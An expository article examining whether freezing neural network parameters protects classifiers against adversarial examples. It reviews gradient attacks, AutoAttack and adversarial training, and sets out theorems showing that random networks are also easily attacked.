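# Freezing parameters in deep networks as a defence against adversarial examples: claims, mechanisms and limits

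## Adversarial examples and what it means to freeze a parameter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a neural network misclassifies it. In a well-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many ways to make networks harder to fool, including freezing some or all of a network's parameters, which are its internal numbers. Freezing a parameter means leaving it unchanged while any others are trained.

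### The network and its parameters

A feed-forward network turns an input into a prediction through a sequence of layers. Write the input as a vector $x$ with $n$ entries. For an image, the entries are brightness values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Set $h_0 = x$. Each hidden layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$, adds a vector of biases $b_\ell$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry:

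$$h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L-1.$$

A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output layer is linear, $z = W_L h_{L-1} + b_L$. The entries of $z$ are the class scores, or logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Convolutional networks, long the usual kind for images, have the same form, but each layer applies small filters, often three pixels by three, at every position in the image.

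The weights and biases are the network's parameters, $\theta$. Training usually starts from random values and lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the scores favour a class other than the correct one, $y$. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter, working backwards from the output by the chain rule, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

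Continuing the backward computation all the way to the input gives the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$, called the input gradient. Although ordinary training does not need this gradient, an attacker needs it to determine which way to change each pixel.

### Small changes with large effects

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Take an input $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$. A perturbation $\delta$ makes $x + \delta$ an adversarial example if the highest score at $x+\delta$ belongs to some other class, $x + \delta$ is still a valid image, and $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. To find such a $\delta$, the attacker tries to solve

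$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

a search for the highest loss inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the original image.

The norm determines the shape of the ball. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single entry, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Under the $L_2$ norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of 1.74, more than three times the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for that dataset.

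*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single linear unit with output $w^\top x$ to explain why such small changes matter. If the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative one, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights and $n$ is the number of inputs. This holds however the weights were set. The limit on the change to each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with $n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the output moves by about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

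Random noise is far less effective than a chosen perturbation of the same size, because the noise's positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Researchers therefore study the two separately.

### How attackers search

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy carried the linear calculation over to deep networks by treating the loss as approximately linear near $x$. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

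$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)).$$

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits legible. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9%.

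Since the loss of a deep network is only roughly linear, one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the permitted ball to the nearest point in it. The attacker usually starts at a random point in the ball and may repeat the search from several starting points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that attacks relying only on gradients would not find much better maxima than PGD.

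That conjecture depends on well-behaved gradients and a well-tuned attack. Croce and Hein found two reasons why PGD, as researchers commonly ran it, made networks look stronger than they were. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre loss. The cross-entropy loss can also go flat. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand doesn't change its predictions, but the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found much the same problem in one published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack work again. The defence had obfuscated gradients, which prevent gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples but don't remove them.

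Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
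- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works from up to 5,000 queries to the network.

Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They recommended the suite as a minimum test for any new defence. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

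### Robust accuracy and the attacker's knowledge

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Suppose a network gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack succeeds on 40 of those 90. Its ordinary or "clean" accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The true robust accuracy may be lower than 50%, since a better attack might have succeeded on more images. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the attack, norm and budget used to measure it.

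Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. For a network with frozen weights, this includes the frozen values. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker without access to the target can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often succeeds.

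Accuracy can differ widely between these settings. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% accurate against black-box and transfer attacks. Testing a defence only against transfer attacks is therefore a weaker test. NIST analyses white-box attacks, despite their strong assumptions, because they test a system against the worst case.

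### Adversarial training

The most successful general defence so far is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, for each batch of training images, the procedure holds the current parameters fixed, runs PGD to find damaging perturbations, and then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Training* that the inner step always works against fixed weights. The weights are fixed only during the search for $\delta$. This is unrelated to freezing a parameter for the whole of training.

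Adversarial training needs examples that are regenerated as the network changes and chosen to fool it. In an early version based on FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a maxout network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel instead, the error was still 86.2%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack for all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench then listed. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder datasets, with 100 and 1,000 classes respectively.

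| Dataset | Norm and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust model reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks usually score close to zero on the same robustness test, so rival defences should be compared with these figures instead. Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that models in this group scored an average of 7.59 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

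### Freezing a parameter

To freeze a parameter is to withhold its updates. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, gradient descent with freezing changes parameter $i$ by the rule

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, m_i \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a trainable parameter and 0 for a frozen one. Wimmer, Mehnert and Condurache (2023), in *Dimensionality Reduced Training by Pruning and Freezing*, define the freezing rate as the share of parameters left frozen at their random initial values. Pruning, which removes weights by setting them to zero, is then the special case of freezing at zero.

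A frozen weight still does its full work in the network. It multiplies its input in the forward pass exactly as a trained weight would, and it also appears in the backward pass. Written out, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_L^\top \nabla_z \mathcal{L},$$

where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of $\phi$ at layer $\ell$. Every weight matrix is in the product, frozen or not. Training can skip part of this calculation. If the first $k$ of $L$ layers are frozen, the backward pass may stop at the first trainable layer, as *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves. An attacker simply carries on through the remaining $k$ layers to the input. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, a programmer freezes a weight by switching off its `requires_grad` flag. The attacker switches on the same flag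 for the image.

Frozen weights can be random, designed or learned in earlier training. Random ones keep the values drawn at initialisation. Extreme learning machines, for example, freeze whole layers at random values, and the random features model trains only the output layer on top of random hidden ones. Weights are designed when, for instance, an engineer fixes a layer's filters to detect edges at chosen angles. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network already trained on a large dataset, freezes its early layers and trains the remaining ones on a new task. These cases have little in common beyond keeping the frozen weights unchanged during training, and a result about random weights need not hold for weights learned in earlier training.

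The usual reasons for freezing parameters are unrelated to adversarial attacks. Fewer trainable parameters mean fewer gradients to compute and store. Random frozen weights also take almost no storage because, as Wimmer and colleagues note, a pseudorandom number generator can recreate them from a single seed. In transfer learning, freezing protects useful features from being overwritten. *DINO-MX* (2025), a framework for training image models, freezes the first layers by default on the grounds that they capture general features that carry over well to new tasks. The forward pass must still run through the frozen layers, which limits the savings. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) proposes storing and reusing those layers' outputs, which is possible because frozen layers always produce the same output for the same image.

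### Fixed weights at the time of attack

Freezing weights during training can improve robustness to adversarial examples only by changing the parameters that training produces. An attacker who alters an image does not change any weights, and the weights of an ordinary deployed network are already fixed when the altered image arrives. If two networks have the same architecture and identical parameters, they compute the same function, have the same input gradients, and misclassify the same adversarial examples, even if one was trained with half its weights frozen and the other with none frozen.

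For a given architecture, freezing parameters cannot lower the best attainable adversarial loss. It restricts the outer minimisation in the min-max problem to a subset of the possible parameter values, and the minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Freezing could still help in practice, because ordinary training does not minimise adversarial loss and adversarial training may not reach the minimum.

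NIST classifies altering a finished model's inputs as evasion, an attack made at deployment. In poisoning, the attacker instead interferes with the training data or the parameters themselves. Later training can also damage a model without any attacker, when new data overwrite what it had learned. Freezing directly addresses this kind of harm because a frozen weight cannot change, but freezing some weights may not preserve an ability that depends on all of them. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) froze three of a language model's 36 layers while training it further on faulty code. They found that freezing helped only briefly, and after ten steps accuracy on mathematics problems was 73.05% with freezing and 73.60% without.

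## The argument that frozen weights protect, and its premises

If freezing can help only by changing the parameters a network has after training, anyone who proposes it as a defence needs a reason to expect those parameters to be better. The usual reason given is that ordinary training introduces the weakness. The strongest version of this claim is that a network becomes vulnerable to adversarial examples because training adjusts its hidden weights. If so, a network whose hidden weights keep their random initial values would stay robust even after training its other parameters has made it accurate.

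No published paper appears to make this claim for neural networks in general. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*. They attacked networks built for weather forecasting, chemistry, fluid dynamics, particle physics and wireless communication, and found all of them vulnerable to small, chosen perturbations. They suggested that this vulnerability results naturally from training, because learning to tell concepts apart creates sharp boundaries between them, which a small step along the input gradient can cross. As a possible remedy, they suggested avoiding such training by using randomized neural networks, whose weights are only partly trained.

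Their test of this idea was small. They solved the two-dimensional Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, with an ordinary network and a randomized one, and attacked both with FGSM at seven budgets. They measured the change in each network's error as a multiple of its error before the attack. At a budget of 0.3, the change was 4.061 for the ordinary network and 0.379 for the randomized one. At 0.01, the randomized network did slightly worse, with a change of 0.442 against 0.390 for the ordinary network.

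This is weak evidence. Dividing by the original error makes a network that was inaccurate to begin with look more robust than it is. The randomized network's figure also fell from 0.539 at a budget of 0.05 to 0.053 at 0.15. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows. The single gradient step must therefore have missed the worst perturbations.

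Other papers claim less. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) froze only the filters that combine neighbouring pixels and trained the weights that combine channels. They called the resulting image classifiers "naturally more robust", based on tests with FGSM and two-step PGD at 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. The advantage disappeared when they used adversarial training. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) reports a similar gain for frozen random filters against FGSM at 1/255, but describes it as mainly of academic interest, much smaller than the gain from adversarial training and unlikely to survive attacks with larger budgets.

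Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trace fragile representations to end-to-end backpropagation. They train one layer at a time and freeze each layer before starting the next. Their frozen weights are fitted to the data, using a loss that controls the ratio of between-class to within-class distances. On MNIST and a greyscale CIFAR-10, their networks withstood FGSM better than a network trained by backpropagation. They attribute this robustness to the geometry that the loss produces, and freezing is only part of the training schedule.

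The general claim rests on four premises:

1. Training the hidden weights creates the vulnerability.
2. Weights that training never fits to the data lack it.
3. Training the remaining parameters does not bring it back.
4. An attacker cannot exploit frozen weights.

The last would offer some protection even if one of the others failed.

### Explanations based on learned features

The best theoretical support for blaming the training of hidden weights comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*. They model an input as

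$$x = Mz + \xi,$$

where the columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are orthogonal features, $z$ says how strongly each is present, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, so each input contains few features. The correct label is the sign of $\langle w^\star, z\rangle$, a weighted sum in which all features count about equally. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns this task by gradient descent from random weights. In this model the output weights stay fixed at 1 and only the hidden layer learns.

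Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, after ordinary training, many hidden units have weights of roughly this form, up to scaling:

$$w_i \approx M_j + \sum_{j' \ne j} \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}.$$

The first term is one clean feature. The sum, called a dense mixture, contains a small amount of every other feature, each with a coefficient of order $k/d$. An ordinary input contains few features, so the mixture's response to it is at most about $k/d$ times the input's length. A perturbation that contains a little of every feature produces a response of order $k/\sqrt{d}$ times its length. Ignoring constants, this response is stronger per unit of length by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, or 55 for an input with 3,072 entries.

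The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label on average, and that direction contains some of every feature. Training on clean inputs does not push the weights to remove this mixture. Ordinary training adds it even to hidden units that start as pure features. Even with unlimited examples, the trained network still classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly and nearly all suitably perturbed ones incorrectly.

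Frozen hidden weights avoid the weakness that training creates in this setting, because they cannot accumulate a dense mixture, but Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that leaving them random does not produce a robust classifier. Their result concerns the neural tangent kernel of the same network, in which the features stay at their random initial state and training fits only a linear combination of them. Whatever algorithm does the fitting, the robust error is at least about one half, no better than guessing, against $L_\infty$ perturbations of size $1/k^{100}$. After adversarial training, the full network withstands far larger perturbations, of about $1/k^{1.76}$. A ReLU unit aligned with one feature can zero out signals below its threshold, whereas the kernel model cannot zero out small signals.

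Freezing the hidden weights would also keep adversarial training from working. In this account, adversarial training works by removing the dense mixtures from those weights, and if they are frozen it can only recombine the features already there. The change it makes is small. In experiments on a deep image classifier, most units kept weights close to those from ordinary training, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) build on the same account to argue that adversarial training may fail to learn some useful features, because a newly learned feature brings a mixture that training has not yet removed.

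Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look to the data for the cause. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

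$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Features that are useful but not robustly useful are called non-robust. They help a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse their correlation with the correct label.

To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the new labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the target classes were random. The figure was 43.7% when the target depended on the true class, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer.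 Training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy.

On this view, vulnerability belongs partly to the dataset, and a frozen network should inherit it. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier computes

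$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f f(x)\Big).$$

Freezing the hidden layers fixes the set of features $F$. Training the output layer then sets the weights $w_f$, and ordinary training gives weight to any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Random hidden weights would protect the network only if the features they compute happened to exclude the useful non-robust ones, and drawing weights at random does nothing to ensure that. Frozen features from an adversarially trained network differ because earlier training has already selected them for robustness.

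Researchers dispute how much this account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which look like blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes. Freezing might matter for adversarial bugs, but a set of random weights could have blind spots too.

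*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more recent explanation. It starts from the idea that a layer with $n$ units can represent more than $n$ features, if few are active at once, by giving each feature a direction in the $n$-dimensional space of activations. This is called superposition. More than $n$ directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. During training, the network can learn negative biases that suppress the small errors this causes on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can activate many interfering features by small amounts $\delta_i$ whose effects on a target feature add up to $\sum_i \delta_i \epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the overlap between feature $i$ and the target.

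Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network packed more of them into the same units and became more vulnerable, apart from one temporary dip. Adversarial training reduced this superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they found indirect signs that more robust versions had less superposition. They could not control superposition directly in ResNet18, and they leave open the possibility that adversarial examples also have other causes.

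This account gives little reason to expect frozen weights to protect a network, because random directions also interfere. Two random directions in a 20-dimensional space have a typical overlap of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. Training can rearrange the directions to reduce harmful interference, but a frozen random layer keeps its initial overlaps. If its biases are also frozen, the layer cannot learn to suppress the resulting interference.

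### Random hidden weights and a trained output layer

The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues applies to random weights as well as learned ones. A linear unit with 3,072 random weights, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, typically outputs about $0.5\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or $28\sigma$, for a CIFAR-10 image whose colour values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 can shift that output by about $77\sigma$, almost three times its typical size.

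This calculation covers only a single unit, and proofs for deep networks with entirely random weights require more. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that adversarial perturbations differ in size between random and trained networks, and offers training by stochastic gradient descent as one possible explanation. But an untrained network classifies at about chance level, so resistance to small input changes is of little use until some part of the network has learned the task.

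Training the output layer can produce the vulnerability by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This model is in effect an output layer attached directly to the pixels, with no hidden weights. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.25. A trained output layer on top of frozen random features might do better or worse, but leaving the hidden weights untrained does not guarantee robustness.

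### An attack on frozen weights

Freezing stops weight updates but leaves the input gradient available, so an attacker can still exploit frozen weights. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this.

Let the input be $x = (x_1, x_2)$. The hidden weights are frozen at $(1, -1)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, the output weights are $(1, -1)$, and there are no biases. The network's score is

$$s(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 + x_2),$$

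and it predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. For the input $(1, 0.2)$, the hidden units output 0.8 and 0.7. The score is 0.1, so the network predicts class A, which is correct.

Both hidden units are active, so each ReLU has a slope of 1. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x s = 1 \cdot (1, -1) - 1 \cdot (0.5, 1) = (0.5, -2).$$

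The attacker lowers the score by decreasing $x_1$ and increasing $x_2$. An FGSM step with a budget of 0.05 gives $(0.95, 0.25)$. The hidden units then output 0.7 and 0.725, the score is $-0.025$, and the network predicts class B. The score falls by 2.5 times the budget, so any budget above 0.04 changes the prediction.

The same example shows how much the network's resistance depends on its trainable weights. If training had set the second output weight to $-0.5$ instead of $-1$, the score at $(1, 0.2)$ would be 0.45 and the attacker would need a budget of more than 0.2. The resistance at this point differs by a factor of five between the two cases, although the frozen weights are the same. Whether the network would also classify other inputs correctly with a weight of $-0.5$ depends on the data.

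Some defences do make gradients harder to use, but not by freezing weights in the forward pass. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (2019) studies a training method that sends errors backwards through separate, fixed random weights. Under gradient-based attack on MNIST, networks trained this way were 98% accurate, compared with 0.03% for networks trained with ordinary backpropagation. The suspected reason was that the feedback weights give gradients too inaccurate for a successful attack. But the network does not use those weights to make predictions, so a white-box attacker can ignore them and differentiate the forward computation. The result is therefore evidence of obfuscated gradients more than of robustness.

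Dong and Xu (2023) also use random filters that training never adjusts, but they draw new ones at inference, so the attacker faces a network that keeps changing. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a variant that fixes the filters before training and takes a majority vote of several such models. A defender can also keep frozen weights secret, which limits what the attacker knows but doesn't change the function the network computes.

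### The size and usefulness of the input gradient

What remains possible is that freezing leads training to a network whose input gradient is smaller. The right comparison is with the score. For a two-class network that is roughly linear near $x$, the smallest $L_\infty$ budget that changes the prediction is about

$$\varepsilon^\star \approx \frac{|s(x)|}{\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the worked example this is $0.1/2.5 = 0.04$. Halving both output weights would halve the gradient but also the score, and the attacker would need the same budget as before. Freezing has to raise this ratio, on inputs the network classifies correctly, to make it harder to fool.

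Freezing might instead only obfuscate the gradient, leaving adversarial examples just as close to the original inputs. Zhang and colleagues used attacks with a single gradient step, and Cazenavette and colleagues stopped at two steps because longer attacks were too strong for a good comparison. Neither set of experiments can distinguish obfuscation from a real gain in robustness. That would require many-step attacks from several starting points, together with attacks that use no gradients, on frozen and fully trained networks of similar clean accuracy.

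## Networks whose weights are all random

Theorems published since 2020 show that a network can be easy to attack even when all its weights are random and have never been fitted to data. For any fixed nonzero input and most random draws of the weights, an attacker can reverse the network's output by changing the input by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length, where $d$ is the number of entries in the input.

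These theorems concern networks with a single output $f(x)$, whose sign determines the predicted class. A perturbation $\delta$ counts as adversarial if it is much shorter than $x$ and $f(x+\delta)$ has the opposite sign to $f(x)$. Lengths are $L_2$ norms unless stated otherwise. The definition doesn't depend on the correct class because an untrained network is right only by chance.

### A random linear function

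The earlier calculation for one random linear unit, done for a CIFAR-10 image, extends to any number of inputs $d$. Write the function as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i.$$

If every entry $x_i$ has size 1 and a coin toss sets each weight $w_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$, the $d$ terms of the sum mostly cancel, leaving a total of size about $\sqrt{d}$. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, the output typically has size about 1, whatever the dimension.

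An attacker who knows the weights can change every entry of the input by 0.03 in whichever direction pushes the output towards the opposite sign. Together, these changes shift the output by $0.03\,d/\sqrt{d} = 0.03\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ the shift is 3. The original output has an absolute value below 3 for about 99.7% of weight draws, so the attack nearly always succeeds. The input has length 100 and the perturbation has length 3, a change of 3%.

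For a typical draw, the attacker needs even less than 3%. The distance from $x$ to the nearest point where a linear function changes sign is $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. The gradient here has length 1, so a typical output of 1 puts the boundary at a distance of about 1, or 1% of the input's length. The boundary is a flat surface through the origin, at right angles to the weight vector. In high dimensions, a randomly oriented weight vector is almost at right angles to any given input, so the boundary passes close to that input.

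### From a linear function to a ReLU network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, carried this argument over to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\, \phi(w_j \cdot x).$$

The entries of each weight vector $w_j$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$, so each vector has length about 1. Each output weight $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$.

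1. **The output stays of order 1.** Each hidden unit receives a standard Gaussian input $Z$. The random signs $a_j$ make the contributions of different units cancel on average, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2]$. For the ReLU this is 1/2, so the output is typically about 0.7.
2. **The input gradient is large compared with the output.** The gradient is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_j a_j \phi'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$, and its expected squared length is $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(Z)^2]$. For the ReLU this is also 1/2, because about half the units are active. A gradient of length 0.7 may not seem large, but the input has length $\sqrt{d}$. If the inputs are rescaled to length 1 and the outputs stay the same, the gradient has a length of order $\sqrt{d}$.
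3. **The gradient barely changes over the short step.** A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. With $d = 10{,}000$, a perturbation of length 1 turns the input by at most about 0.01 radians. If its direction is unrelated to the weights, it switches about one unit in 300, which changes the gradient by roughly 8% of its length.

The output is therefore about 0.7, it falls by about 0.7 for each unit of distance along the gradient, and it keeps falling at nearly that rate. A step of length about 1 typically brings it to zero, as in the linear case, and a slightly longer one reverses its sign. Bubeck and colleagues make this precise with a general inequality. If the attacker takes the gradient step that would change a linear function by $\eta$, the true change differs from $\eta$ by at most

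$$|\eta| \cdot \sup_{\delta} \frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x + \delta)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|},$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all perturbations no longer than the step.

Most of the difficulty in the proof is bounding this ratio. The attacker computes the step from the weights, so the proof has to cover every direction at once, not just one chosen independently of the weights. It bounds the gradient's change on a fine grid of perturbations, then extends the bound to the points in between.

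For the ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along $\sum_j a_j w_j$ also works. This direction is the same for every input, so the attacker does not need the gradient at $x$ and can tell which way to move along it from the sign of the output. The output changes by about 0.5 per unit of length in this direction, compared with 0.7 along the gradient, so the step has to be about 1.4 times as long.

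### The theorems and their conditions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for deep networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that maps many dimensions to few almost certainly does not shrink any output direction to nearly nothing. This remains true after deleting the columns for inactive units, as long as a constant fraction of the units are active. The input gradient is a product of such matrices, so its length stays above a constant throughout a neighbourhood of $x$. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, therefore keeps moving the output towards zero and past it.

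Earlier theorems had shown that for some input distributions, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any classifier that assigns a substantial share of inputs to each class has adversarial examples near most inputs. In those theorems the vulnerability comes from the data, but in Daniely and Schacham's result it comes from the network, because the result holds for any input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

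Daniely and Schacham conjectured that their result would hold without the shrinking layers. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for most widths of a single hidden layer, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper networks. The narrowest layer before a given point in a deep network limits how many dimensions a neighbourhood of $x$ can occupy at that point. Bartlett and colleagues divide the network at these bottlenecks and bound the change in the gradient one segment at a time.

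These proofs all put an upper limit on the width of the layers, which left open whether extremely wide random networks are safer. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the limit. They show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, but not in every direction around $x$. This is difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. With one hidden layer, however, the units' states at $x$ depend on the weight matrix $W$ only through the product $Wx$. Once that product is known, the rest of $W$ is still random and independent of it, so standard probability theory applies. The result also covers Gaussian processes, the random functions that infinitely wide random networks become.

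| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Activation $\phi$ | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues, first theorem | One | Less than exponential in $d$ | Smooth | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues, second theorem | One | From about $d \log^2 d$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | ReLU | One gradient step |
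| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One gradient step |
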